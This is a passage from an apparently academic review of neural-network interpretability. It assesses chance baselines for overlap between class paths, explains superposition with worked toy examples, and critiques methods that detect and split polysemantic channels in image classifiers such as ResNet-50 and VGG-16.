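Suppose a layer has n channels, and each of two unrelated paths includes any given channel with probability p. On average, the paths share np² channels and together contain n(2p − p²). Dividing the first number by the second gives the overlap to expect by chance:

expected overlap ≈ p / (2 − p)

The formula gives a chance overlap of 0.07 at a density of 13.5 per cent, the average for VGG-16 paths under Distillation Guided Routing, and 0.5 at a density of two thirds. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) uses an equivalent formula for pruned networks that keep 5 per cent of their weights. The chance overlap for those networks is about 0.026, and the measured overlaps were well above it.

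The older work on class paths does not report this baseline. Solving the formula for density gives the value at which two random paths would overlap as much as the published ones (own arithmetic).

| Published overlap | What it compares | Density that would give it by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | Digit 1 and the other digits in LeNet | 52% |
| 0.5 | Average pair of digits in LeNet | 67% |
| 0.6 | Digits 5 and 8 in LeNet | 75% |
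| 0.74 | VGG-16 classes not involved in the mistake, ImageNet | 85% |
| 0.9 | Any two classes in the first seven layers of VGG-16 | 95% |

For LeNet, it is fairer to draw random paths only from the connections that at least one digit uses, because many others could never be on a path, such as those from a corner of the picture that no digit reaches. This pool is only 13.8 per cent of the network's connections, and random paths of that size or smaller drawn from the whole network would overlap by 0.07 at most. If each digit used a random two thirds of the pool, the average overlap would be 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if all ten digits used the same sixth of the pool and each had a further twelfth to itself. No two digits would share anything specific to them in either case, so the average alone is not evidence of shared concepts.

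The differences between digits are better evidence, but path size could produce them too. If most digits used two thirds of the pool and the digit 1 used only 42 per cent, the digit 1 would have an overlap of 0.35 with the others by chance. The digit 1 quite likely has a smaller path because it is often a single stroke, and dark pixels that enter the network as zeros contribute nothing, so they cannot be on an effective path. Reporting each digit's path size alongside the overlaps would show how much of the pattern is not due to path size and could reflect the digits' shapes.

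The claim that paths are almost exclusive also requires a baseline. Two random sets of 52 filters out of 512 would share only about five, so paths chosen without regard to class would also look nearly exclusive. An overlap below five would support the claim, while an overlap well above five would suggest that classes share filters.

A single overlap figure for the whole network can also mislead when densities differ greatly from layer to layer. *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks* keeps every filter in the lower layers, so two of its class paths that shared no filters in the last six layers would still have an overlap of 0.65 over the whole network (1,152 shared filters out of 1,776). Hu and colleagues found an overlap of about 0.9 in the early layers of VGG-16 and suggest that the classes share low-level information there. This is probably true, but keeping 95 per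 cent of the channels at random would produce the same overlap.

Their comparison of mistaken classes with other classes is sounder, because both figures come from the same method and most of the chance overlap cancels out in the difference. But it lacks a measure of how much a sub-architecture varies between repeated searches. The gates start at random values, and a gap of two percentage points means little if two searches for the same class differ by ten.

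### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer work has added several of these controls, though mostly for units other than channels. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) searched vision transformers for the connections that each class needs. In OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with text, the connections for two breeds of corgi overlapped more with each other than with those for a revolver or a tench. The revolver's connections overlapped most with those for other guns. Backgrounds are unlikely to explain these overlaps, because the method looks for connections that carry the difference between each photograph and a copy in which software has removed the object and filled the gap.

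Żukowska and colleagues also repeated the search for the same class with different photographs, and the resulting lists of connections had an overlap of only 0.6 to 0.8. For lists of equal length, this means between a tenth and a quarter of the connections on one list are missing from another. The researchers suggest that several partly different sets of connections can do the same job. Whatever the reason, one search is not enough to establish that a particular connection belongs to a class or that two classes share it.

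The variation between searches can be as large as the effect under study. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits from inputs in the same frequency band overlapped more than circuits from different bands in all five models, but the gap was only 0.51 to 1.56 times the standard deviation between repeated draws. The paper therefore advises caution about such structural differences, and the same caution applies to small gaps between class paths.

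Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do ResNets Route?*, have the most thorough controls. A ResNet consists of blocks that each add a correction to their input. They ran ResNet-18 with every combination of its eight corrections switched on or off, and ResNet-34 with every combination of its sixteen. They used the outputs to calculate how much each set of blocks contributes beyond what its smaller subsets contribute. For each image, they listed the sets with the largest contributions, and then they compared the lists.

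Lists for images of the same class overlapped more than lists for different classes. For contributions to the predicted class's score, the gap was at most 0.125 in ResNet-18 and 0.044 in ResNet-34. It almost vanished when Yan and colleagues shuffled the class labels, so it was a real effect of class. But most of the overlap was unrelated to class. When they ranked the sets by their effect on all 1,000 scores and kept about 13 per cent, an image's list overlapped with a single list for the whole dataset by an average of 0.871 in ResNet-18 and 0.892 in ResNet-34. Two random lists of that length would overlap by about 0.07.

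The small remaining differences were surprisingly informative about class. Yan and colleagues took each image's 32 strongest sets for the predicted class and looked for the image with the most similar list. That image came from the same class 24.2 per cent of the time in ResNet-18 and 9.9 per cent in ResNet-34, against 0.1 per cent by chance. This supports the idea that paths carry information about class, but it also counts against attributing that information to single members of a path. A block of a ResNet contains whole layers, which process every image, so it is implausible that blocks 3 and 5 together encode "corgi". The lists still carry information about class, which shows that a pattern of units can indicate a class even if none of the units encodes a concept.

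The strongest evidence that overlap follows meaning, and not just appearance, comes from networks with built-in routing. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each input to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) lists, for each of 200 classes of small photographs, the experts that were active in at least 60 per cent of the class's images. It compares all 19,900 pairs of classes and measures each pair's overlap relative to the other pairs, so that experts common to every class do not inflate the result. Related classes shared more experts than unrelated ones, including some related classes that do not look alike. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) also found that similar classes use similar neurons, although it measured this with cosine similarity,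 which, like distance, is unchanged by rotation.

### From a shared path to a shared channel

Much of the case still holds after these corrections. Paths overlap more when classes are more similar, and this pattern appears across many pairs of classes, several kinds of network and several selection methods. In the better-controlled work, shared backgrounds and experts common to all classes do not explain it. The simplest explanation is that networks use some of the same components for similar classes, and some of those components probably represent concepts the classes share.

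This conclusion is about averages, and we can infer very little from it about any one channel. In Hu and colleagues' ImageNet results for VGG-16, the sub-architectures of unrelated classes overlap by 73.7 per cent on average. If sub-architectures are roughly equal in size, about 85 of every 100 channels on one class's list are also on an unrelated class's list. For a class that the network confuses with the first, the number is about 88 (both converted from the published averages). Even if all the additional sharing comes from shared concepts, it accounts for only three of the 88 channels, and the overlap does not show which three. Someone who picked one of the 88 and looked for the concept behind it would usually be examining a channel that the class shares with almost every other class.

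Shorter paths would reduce this common core, but they cannot prevent unrelated classes from sharing channels when the classes far outnumber the separate paths that fit in a layer. Ten class paths of 52 filters need 520 filters, so in a layer of 512 they can be almost completely separate. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, paths of the same length would put the average filter on about 100 class paths (52,000 / 512). A few filters might be shared only by related classes, since ImageNet contains over a hundred breeds of dog, but it has too few families of that size for this to be true of every filter.

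## How superposition puts one channel on the paths of unrelated classes

A layer with fewer channels than classes can still separate the classes if each one uses its own combination of channels. Superposition is the leading explanation of how networks come to share channels among unrelated features in this way. If it is right, the paths of unrelated classes will routinely overlap simply because channels are scarce.

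### Six classes on four channels

This is easy to check by hand in an invented layer with four channels and six unrelated classes, A to F. Each class has a different pair of channels. An image of a class sets that class's pair to 1 and leaves the other two channels at 0. The score for a class is the sum of the channels in its pair.

| Class | Its channels | Score when only A is present | Score when A and F are present |
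|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 and 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1 and 4 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 2 and 3 | 1 | 2 |
| E | 2 and 4 | 1 | 2 |
| F | 3 and 4 | 0 | 2 |

When class A appears alone, it wins by 2 to 1. The code is symmetrical, so the same is true of every other class, and four channels are enough to recognise six classes.

Each class's path is its pair of channels. Removing either channel would leave the class tied with two others, so a method that looks for the channels a prediction needs should find both. Each channel is then on the paths of three classes. Of the 15 pairs of classes, 12 share one channel, which gives them a Jaccard overlap of 1/3. The other three pairs (A and F, B and E, C and D) share none. Channel 1 is on the paths of A, B and C, which the example defines as unrelated, so the semantic reading is wrong to infer that the channel encodes a concept they share.

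Now suppose that another layer of four channels represents cars and buses. Channel 1 responds to wheels, channel 2 to a car's bonnet, and channel 3 to a long row of passenger windows. The path for "car" is channels 1 and 2, the path for "bus" is channels 1 and 3, and their overlap is again 1/3. Unlike A and B, these classes share a concept, but their paths list the same channels as those for A and B, so any number calculated from the lists alone will be the same. Correcting for chance does not help, since two random paths that each include half the channels would also overlap by about 1/3. Telling the two cases apart requires looking at the images. A photograph of a loose wheel would activate channel 1 by itself, which no single class does in the six-class code.

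The last column of the table shows that the code fails when two classes whose paths share no channels appear together. A and F together turn on all four channels, so all six classes score 2. B and E together produce exactly the same activations, as do C and D, so no later layer could distinguish the three pairs. Classes with overlapping paths cause less confusion. If A and B appear together and their activations add up, each scores 3 and no other class scores more than 2.

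The code is therefore useful only if the classes seldom appear together. If each class is present in 1 per cent of images, independently of the others, about 2.5 per cent of the images that contain any of the six contain more than one. If each is present in 30 per cent of images, about 66 per cent do (both calculated). When classes are rare, though, the code can represent many more classes than there are channels. A layer of 512 channels has 130,816 different pairs, and a class with its own pair would still have the highest score, by 2 to 1, when it appeared alone. If a network used all the pairs, every channel would be on 511 class paths.

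### Why training can produce such codes

The four-channel code is made by hand, but Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn similar codes if their features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely present. Their toy model receives a list of numbers, x, with one number for each feature. A feature is zero with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to compress x into a shorter list, h, and then reconstruct the original:

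h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is one feature's direction in h. The constants in b, one for each feature, shift the results up or down before the ReLU. Training reduces the squared error of the reconstruction, with errors in important features weighted more heavily.

With five features and only two dimensions in h, the number of features the network represented depended on their sparsity. When the features were dense, it represented the two most important ones at right angles and left out the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it represented four of them, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent it represented all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

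A version without the ReLU never represented more features than it had dimensions. Its loss behaves roughly like the sum of two terms:

loss ~ Σ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

Here Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and |Wᵢ| is the length of its direction. The first term falls as the network represents more features at full length. The second term sums interference over all pairs of different features, and it is above zero whenever two directions are not at right angles. In the four-channel code, the directions for A and B, scaled to length 1, have a dot product of 1/2, so B seems half present whenever A is present. This is the score of 1 that B receives in the table. Without a ReLU, such errors always add at least as much to the loss as representing the extra feature removes.

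The ReLU can filter out small errors. If the next layer subtracts 1 from every score in the table and sets negative results to zero, an image of A scores 1 for A and 0 for every other class, so the interference is gone. But when A and F appear together, the same subtraction leaves all six classes at 1.

The harm from this failure depends on how often features appear together. A feature present in one input out of 100 is useful in that input, but it coincides with another equally rare feature in only one input out of 10,000. As features become rarer, the harm from such coincidences shrinks much faster than the benefit of representing them. Elhage and colleagues make the same point by splitting the loss by the number of features present. At high sparsity, inputs with one feature or none account for most of the total loss.

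Image classifiers meet this condition more easily because a convolutional layer has a separate set of activations at each position. Most positions do not contain a dog's head, even in a photograph of a dog. If A is on the left of a picture and F is on the right, the four channels still represent them separately. Their activations mix only when a later step combines the positions, as ResNet-50 does when it averages each channel over the whole image before computing the class scores.

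Superposition has drawbacks even when features are sparse. In the toy model, an attacker could disturb one feature by making small changes to the features that overlapped with it, and Elhage and colleagues found that the model's vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. They hesitate to say how far this explains adversarial images in practice. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2025 that also connects strong superposition to an error roughly inversely proportional to the layer's width, provided that the features are about equally common. Doubling the width would then roughly halve the error.

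The toy model also suggests which features will share a dimension. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions, while those that always did tended to get directions at right angles, which kept them from interfering. This is a problem for the semantic reading, because two classes that never appear in the same picture, such as clocks and cauliflowers, are good candidates for sharing. It also makes it less informative to check whether a pairing recurs in separately trained networks. Recurrence would point to a real connection if superposition grouped features at random. But if networks group features by how often they occur together, the same unrelated pair could recur in networks trained on the same photographs.

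### From shared directions to shared channels

These results concern directions in h, whereas a path consists of individual channels. In the toy model, rotating h and adjusting W to match leaves the output unchanged, so no single number in h is special. Elhage and colleagues therefore built a second model that also applies a ReLU to the compressed list, h = ReLU(Wx). The ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes individual neurons meaningful units, like the channels of a convolutional layer. For each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks with ten features and five neurons and examined the best one.

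When each feature was present at least half the time, every neuron represented a single feature. When each was present between about 20 and 50 per cent of the time, three neurons still represented one feature each, while the other two together represented three. One of these three features switched on the first neuron of the pair, another switched on the second, and the third switched on both. When features were present no more than 4 per cent of the time, each corresponded to a pair of neurons.

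This last arrangement is a slightly larger version of the four-channel code, and the network learned it without anyone designing it. Five neurons form ten pairs. If each of the ten features has its own pair, every neuron helps represent four features, and 30 of the 45 pairs of features overlap by 1/3 (calculated from the reported pattern).

Elhage and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the model. Its task is only to reproduce its input, so the ReLU on the neurons gets in the way, and the network avoids using it where possible. They therefore trained a third network to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons, a task that needs the ReLU. The same shift occurred as features became sparser. Every neuron served one feature when the features were dense, and all the neurons were highly polysemantic when each feature was present only 0.1 per cent of the time.

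At intermediate levels of sparsity, many neurons had one primary feature with a large weight and one or more secondary features with smaller weights. The strongest activations of such a neuron come almost entirely from its primary feature. If channels in image classifiers work this way, a channel named after the photographs that activate it most, as is common, will have a name that reflects only its primary feature. The channel could then be on the path of a class that uses a secondary feature, even though its name has nothing to do with that class.

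Other neurons in the same network suppressed the false signal that would have made one feature appear present when another was active. In an image classifier, Distillation Guided Routing could put such a channel on a path because removing it would change the prediction. The channel would cancel interference from a feature that the class does not have, so a search for what it encodes about the class would find nothing.

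### The car feature on dog channels

The best-known example from a real image classifier is in InceptionV1. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in one of the network's middle layers that detects cars by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs, and it has no comparable car neuron.

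InceptionV1 separates cars from dogs and then mixes them again, which counts against the objection that it may never have separated them. Olah and colleagues think this mixing lets the network keep more of its neurons for important tasks. The network has more than a hundred breeds of dog to distinguish, so it needs many dog neurons, and these can also carry the car feature as long as cars and dogs do not appear together.

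A class path for a type of car would probably include the car neuron in the first of these layers and several dog neurons in the next. The semantic reading would then be correct in the first layer and wrong in the second, where it would make cars and dogs look related. The path would correctly list the neurons that carry the car feature, but in the second layer the feature would belong to the combination of neurons, and each neuron's main meaning would be misleading.

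Cars and dogs might share some property for which we have no name. Olah and colleagues consider this possibility for a different neuron in InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They generated images that activate the neuron as strongly as possible. The images contained eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, each clearly recognisable and not blended with the others, so a hidden common property seems unlikely for this neuron. The car circuit lacks similar evidence, and a single circuit in one network cannot establish how often neurons respond to unrelated features.

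Elhage and colleagues add that the proportion of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 rises with depth. They attribute this to features in later layers being more specific and therefore rarer, as a floppy ear is rarer than an edge. Wang and colleagues found that gate values also separated classes best in the later layers. A layer can evidently contain more information about class while its individual channels become harder to interpret.

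### Concepts spread over several filters

Counting how many filters a concept needs gives broader evidence. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) mainly tested AlexNet, using more than 60,000 images that people had labelled with objects, parts, materials, colours and other concepts. For 682 of these concepts, the labels also mark exactly where the concept appears in the image. For each concept, they found the single filter whose strongest activations best matched the marked region. They then learned a weighted combination of all the filters in the layer and compared it with the single filter.

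The combination did at least as well as the best single filter for 75.7 per cent of the concepts in the last convolutional layer and 91.6 per cent in the first. Many of the exceptions were very small objects or concepts with few examples, for which the learned weights overfitted the training images. When Fong and Vedaldi limited the number of filters in the last layer, performance peaked at 8 filters for object parts and materials and at 16 for whole objects. Colours needed 128, which is less surprising for a network trained to recognise objects.

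They also counted how many concepts had the same best filter. Around 15 per cent of the filters in the first layer were the best choice for 20 or more concepts. Much of this overlap follows from the method, because every concept is assigned a best filter, however badly that filter performs, and with 682 concepts and 64 filters the average is 10.7 concepts per filter. A more informative result is that even the best filter for a concept often failed on individual images. For many photographs that contained a dog, the best dog filter marked no part of the animal.

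These findings count against treating a channel as a complete and exclusive detector for one concept. They are weaker evidence for superposition, because concepts that share a filter are often related. One filter in the last layer was involved in recognising sheep, horses and cows, and it seemed to respond to the torsos of grazing animals. This looks like a shared concept, which fits the semantic reading. A network without superposition could also need several filters for "car", such as one each for wheels, windows and headlights, and use the wheel filter for bicycles as well.

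These combinations also differ from routing paths because Fong and Vedaldi chose their weights to locate a concept, and filters can help with this even if the network does not use them for that concept. For example, eight filters might locate "wheel" best, while the network needs only three of them to predict "bicycle".

### Overlap where there is room to avoid it

So far, the case for reused channels has depended on a shortage of channels. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) found the same kind of reuse in networks with no such shortage. Their networks learned logical formulas instead of images, so the researchers knew exactly which features the task required.

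One network had 16 true-or-false inputs and 16 hidden neurons. It had to learn a formula with eight clauses, such as "inputs 3 and 11 are both true", and report whether at least one clause held. Each input belonged to exactly one clause. After training, Adler and colleagues found that the two inputs of a clause had nearly identical weights on the neurons that count as evidence for a true formula. Those on which both weights are positive form the clause's code. Each neuron in the code has a negative bias that cancels the effect of one input alone, but the neuron becomes active when both inputs are true.

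The three fully listed codes overlap by almost the same amount as the classes in the four-channel example (overlaps calculated from the published codes).

| Clauses | Neurons in their codes | Shared neurons | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 11; 9 and 13 | {0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15}; {0, 6, 8, 14} | 0, 6 | 0.25 |
| 3 and 11; 5 and 12 | {0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15}; {6, 8, 9, 10, 15} | 6, 10, 15 | 0.38 |
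| 9 and 13; 5 and 12 | {0, 6, 8, 14}; {6, 8, 9, 10, 15} | 6, 8 | 0.29 |

Neuron 4 responds to four different clauses. If it is active, any of the four may be true, or the true inputs may come from two different clauses. For example, when only inputs 3 and 4 are true, no clause holds, but neurons 0 and 4 are active because they belong to the codes of both inputs. The network's output is still correct because two active neurons give a weaker signal than the six that respond to inputs 3 and 11, and another neuron provides strong evidence against a clause being true.

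The network had 16 neurons for eight clauses, enough to give each clause its own neuron, but it used an overlapping code. Adler and colleagues suggest this happened because there are many more ways to arrange overlapping codes than separate ones, so training is more likely to arrive at an overlapping code and stay there. If each neuron serves one clause or none, there are 9¹⁶ arrangements, or about 2 × 10¹⁵. If each neuron may serve any set of clauses, there are 256¹⁶, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Most of the overlapping arrangements would not compute the formula, so this count does not prove the explanation, which Adler and colleagues present as a hypothesis that needs more evidence.

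Training can also produce polysemantic neurons when the network has enough dimensions to give each feature its own. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which such neurons arose from noise in the network or from a penalty that encourages sparse activity.

The experiments on formulas also show a limit to how many features a network can pack into the same neurons. Adler and colleagues trained networks with 16, 32 and 64 hidden neurons on formulas with more and more clauses, each involving four inputs. Training errors began to accumulate when there were about as many clauses as neurons. The limit for images may be quite different, because it depends on how rare the features are and how accurately the network has to separate them.

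### The case for superposition in real classifiers

In the toy models and the formulas, researchers chose the features and could count them. Nobody has a full list of the features in an image classifier, so superposition in these networks is an inference. Elhage and colleagues support it with evidence that their toy models reproduce patterns seen in real networks, including layers that mix polysemantic neurons with neurons that respond to a single feature. This makes the theory plausible, but other mechanisms predict some of the same observations. Shi and colleagues call patterns of polysemantic units weak evidence for any particular mechanism, and report that nobody has measured how much each possible cause contributes in a trained model.

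A large number of classes does not show that a layer uses superposition, because a few features can distinguish many classes. In a network with 1,000 classes, a layer of 512 channels could distinguish them all with far fewer than 512 features. Ten features that are each present or absent have 1,024 combinations, enough to give every class its own. Each feature could be a real concept shared by hundreds of classes, and each could have a channel to itself. Class paths would then overlap heavily, and every overlap would reflect a shared concept.

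Sparse autoencoders and similar methods, which search for directions that correspond to single features, can recover interpretable features even where there is no superposition, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Their success on a layer is sometimes taken as a sign that its features were in superposition, but it would not be conclusive evidence. The review is mainly about language models and describes superposition in them as a hypothesis, not an established fact.

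When features share dimensions, the overlap may itself be meaningful. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of interference. In incidental interference, a network packs unrelated features together because they rarely appear at the same time. In structural interference, related features share a space because of how they are related, as the days of the week might lie on a circle that represents their order. A and B in the four-channel code are an example of incidental interference, so looking for a connection between them would be a mistake. Treating the overlap between the days of the week as mere compression would miss the order it represents.

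Dimensionality, a standard measure of sharing that Elhage and colleagues introduced, cannot distinguish these cases on its own. A feature's dimensionality is 1 if it has a dimension to itself and lower if it overlaps with others. For a direction of length 1, it is one divided by the sum of the squared dot products with every feature's direction, including its own. In the four-channel code, A has a dot product of 1 with itself, 1/2 with each of four classes and 0 with F, so its dimensionality is 1 / (1 + 4 × 1/4), or 1/2. Ivanov and colleagues illustrate structural interference with heads and tails as two opposite directions, which also have a dimensionality of 1/2. In the toy models, unrelated features also form such opposite pairs.

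The result also depends on what counts as a feature. If "car" and "bus" are the features in the wheel channel example, their directions have a dot product of 1/2 and each has a dimensionality of 0.8, which looks like partial superposition. If the features are wheels, bonnets and rows of windows, each has its own channel and a dimensionality of 1. Ivanov and colleagues go beyond dimensionality and analyse how all the features in a layer are arranged, by finding the separate subspaces within which features interact. They argue that the method applies to any weight matrix, though their proofs about which arrangements form concern the toy model.

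The cause of the sharing matters for whether a larger network would have cleaner paths. If channels are polysemantic because training happened to produce an overlapping code, adding channels may not change that, as the spare neurons in the logical formulas suggest. If superposition is the cause, extra channels should help in principle, but the network may use them to represent more features instead. When Elhage and colleagues doubled the number of dimensions in a toy model that had many more features than it could represent, it represented about twice as many features, and each still had the same share of a dimension.

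## Comparing what feeds a shared channel in each class

In the four-channel examples, cars and buses shared channel 1 because both have wheels, while A and B shared it because channels were scarce. The path lists were identical, but the two cases can be distinguished by which lower channels feed channel 1. A wheel channel gets its input from the same lower channels, such as those for tyres and hubcaps, whether the wheel belongs to a car or a bus. If the lower layer has a separate channel for each of the six classes, channel 1 gets its input from one lower channel when A is present and from another for B.

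Several methods published since 2022 use this difference to find polysemantic channels. They assume that a channel with different inputs in two groups of images encodes a different concept in each group. That assumption holds for A and B, but in some real networks a single concept has two separate sets of inputs.

### Comparing the average inputs of two classes

Hesse and colleagues' test applies most directly to class paths. It first uses their frequency threshold to find channels that are relevant to at least two classes. In the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, a relevant channel must receive more than 3 per cent of the layer's total attribution in more than 75 per cent of a class's training images. The layer has 2,048 channels, so 3 per cent is roughly 60 times the average share. The test therefore excludes channels that contribute only a little to each of many classes.

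For each class, the method then estimates how much every channel in the layer below contributed to the shared channel. It multiplies the lower channel's activation by the gradient, adds up the products over all positions in the image, and averages the result over the class's training images. This gives one list of numbers per class, with an entry for each lower channel. The cosine similarity of the two lists is:

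similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the average contributions of lower channel i in the two classes. The similarity is 1 if the same lower channels contribute in the same proportions, and 0 if no lower channel contributes in both classes. Doubling every contribution in one class doesn't change the similarity, so the test compares where the input comes from, not how strong it is overall. If the similarity is below 0.5, Hesse and colleagues count the channel as polysemantic for that pair of classes.

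For channel 1660, the similarity between "digital clock" and "cauliflower" is 0.47. Pictured as directions, the two lists are about 62 degrees apart, and the threshold is 60 degrees, so the researchers' main example passes only narrowly. An image generated to activate the channel as strongly as possible provides some separate support, since it contains both cauliflower patterns and parts of digital clocks. The displayed photographs are weaker evidence that the channel responds evenly to both classes, because the researchers chose six patches from the 16 strongest images so that both classes were equally represented.

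Hesse and colleagues say they picked all three thresholds by hand. For the 0.5 threshold, they used WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy by meaning, so that two breeds of dog are closer together than a clock and a cauliflower. For every pair of classes that shared a relevant channel, they plotted the pair's WordNet similarity against the similarity of the channel's inputs. Almost all the pairs below 0.5 were far apart in WordNet. The test therefore seldom classifies a channel as polysemantic because of two closely related classes, such as two breeds of dog.

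Since they used this plot to choose the threshold, it can't also serve as evidence that the threshold is right. A fair check would set the threshold on some of the class pairs, or on one network, and test it on others. WordNet also groups objects by what they are, not by what they look like. A honeycomb and a chainlink fence are unrelated as objects, but both consist of repeated cells, and a channel could respond to that pattern in both. If its inputs differed enough between the two classes to fall below 0.5, the channel would be classified as polysemantic, and the WordNet plot would make that look correct.

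The threshold also needs a chance baseline, as Jaccard overlap does. The lower channels' activations have passed through a ReLU, so they are normally zero or positive, and each lower channel has the same weight to the shared channel in both classes. Its contributions in the two classes therefore have the same sign. This means no product in the formula is negative, and even unrelated classes will usually have a similarity above zero. If each class used a random half of the lower channels, all equally strongly, the expected similarity would be about 0.5, and if each used a random tenth, about 0.1 (both calculated). A similarity of 0.47 could therefore be at chance level or well above it, depending on how many lower channels each class uses. Calculating the similarity for randomly chosen pairs of classes that activate the channel would show which.

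### Splitting the channel

Hesse and colleagues also tested whether a channel's two roles can be separated. Suppose the input to channel 1660 has a part P that matters mainly for clocks, a part Q that matters mainly for cauliflowers, and a part R that matters about equally for both. They replace the channel with three new ones:

- a clock channel, which receives P + R
- a cauliflower channel, which receives Q + R
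- a residual channel, which receives only R

Adding the first two and subtracting the residual gives P + Q + R, the original input, so the network's output stays the same. Any division of the connections would give this result, so an unchanged output is not evidence that the division is right.

A connection counts as mainly for cauliflowers if its average contribution for cauliflowers, multiplied by a factor ρ between 0 and 1, exceeds its average contribution for clocks. The rule for clocks is the same with the classes swapped. Hesse and colleagues applied this procedure to every polysemantic channel they found in the layer and measured the new channels on validation images not used for the split. The table gives the average activation of each new channel as a percentage of the original channel's.

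| Photographs | Channel for first class | Channel for second class | Residual channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First class | 114% | −9% | about 0% |
| Second class | −21% | 125% | about 0% |

Each new channel responds strongly to its own class and barely to the other. The values above 100 per cent probably come from connections that lower the original channel's activation. If a connection lowers the activation mainly on clock photographs, the rule removes it from the clock channel and leaves it in the cauliflower channel, which can then become negative on clocks.

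The first two columns minus the residual should give 100 per cent, but they give 105 and 104. This may be because the published rule, taken literally, deletes some connections from all three new channels. It does so when a connection lowers the original channel's activation about equally in both classes, because a negative number becomes larger when multiplied by a factor below 1. Bağcı and colleagues, whose 2026 method builds on this one, avoid the problem by comparing absolute sizes.

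A bigger reservation is that Hesse and colleagues chose ρ automatically to best separate the activations of the two new channels on training images of the two classes. They then measured the same kind of separation on other images for the table. The split therefore does not depend on particular photographs, but the procedure might separate almost any two classes whose inputs differ somewhat. The choice of ρ may also explain the near-zero residual, because as ρ approaches 1, the rule assigns nearly every connection to one class or the other, leaving few for the residual channel.

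As controls, it would be useful to apply the same split to two dog breeds that share a channel with similar inputs, and to two random halves of one class. If the new channels separated these groups nearly as well, the results in the table would be little evidence about concepts. Photographs from other classes would be a further test. If the clock channel encodes digits, it should also respond to odometers and scoreboards, and the cauliflower channel should not.

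### Clustering the inputs of single photographs

A channel can also have different inputs within one class, which class averages conceal. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, therefore compared single photographs. For each channel in the penultimate layer of a ResNet, the method works as follows:

1. Find the 100 images that activate the channel most strongly.
2. For each image, estimate how much every channel in the layer below contributed.
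3. Divide the 100 lists of contributions into two groups with k-means, which places each list with the group whose average is nearest.
4. Treat each group as a "virtual neuron", and assign any new image to the group whose average is nearest to its own list.

The method does not change the network, since a virtual neuron is only a label for a group of images. In ResNet-50, the method separated hairy dogs from mazes, printed letters from orcas, and badgers from the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs.

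To measure how different the groups were, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each image to the part that activated the channel and passed the crop through CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. CLIP represents an image as a list of numbers, and similar images tend to have similar lists. They then compared the average distance between lists from the same group with the average between lists from different groups.

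By this measure, clustering the inputs produced clearer groups than clustering the activations of the channel's own layer, an approach from 2023. This held in ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, and for two to five groups. In ResNet-101, clustering the inputs was almost as good as clustering the cropped images with DINOv2, which Dreyer and colleagues treat as close to ideal. Activations do worse because they reflect everything in the photograph. For example, one channel responded to vegetation on the horizon, but its layer's activations also changed depending on whether the photograph contained a boat or an aeroplane, which was irrelevant to that channel.

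This is good evidence for looking at inputs, because both methods sorted the same images into the same number of groups. It does not establish how many channels are polysemantic, because k-means always returns two groups when set to find two, even for a channel that responds to one thing. If 100 images were evenly spaced along a line, with no clusters, k-means would cut the line in the middle, and the average distance between the groups would be about three times the average distance within them. The ratio is usually smaller when the lists are long.

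Dreyer and colleagues rank channels by how far apart the two groups are, rather than treating every split as a sign of polysemanticity. They estimate that a few hundred of the 2,048 channels in ResNet-50 stand out. Most channels seem to have one main meaning. But it is hard to say where polysemanticity begins without knowing how large a gap to expect for a channel with a single meaning. Two groups can also be too few. One channel seemed to have three meanings, and splitting its images in two did not separate those meanings well.

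The choice of images matters too. A set of 100 photographs can cover at most 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and often covers far fewer. If a channel has a weaker secondary feature, as many neurons in the toy models do, a class that depends on that feature may have no photographs in the set.

### Attempts at a baseline

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, tried to measure polysemanticity against chance by grouping images rather than the inputs from lower channels. For each channel in the last two stages of ResNet-50, they took the 50 image patches that activated it most strongly, represented them with CLIP, and used k-means to sort them into two to five groups. They scored how well separated the groups were, how closely they matched the images' class labels, and how clearly CLIP could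 name each group. They then compared each score with a distribution meant to represent chance and multiplied the results.

The baseline for separation is flawed because it rotates all the CLIP representations together, which leaves every distance between them unchanged. The groups are therefore just as well separated after the rotation, apart from small differences caused by the random starting points of k-means. The comparison should give every channel a score of about one half, whether its images form two clusters or a single cloud. A better baseline would use artificial points drawn from a single cloud with the same overall spread as the real ones.

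The other two scores do not isolate polysemanticity either. Groups of wheel patches could match the class labels, with bicycles in one group and trucks in another, even if the channel encoded only wheels. The naming score measures how much better the best name fits a group than the second-best name, but it does not require the groups to have different names, so both could be named "dog".

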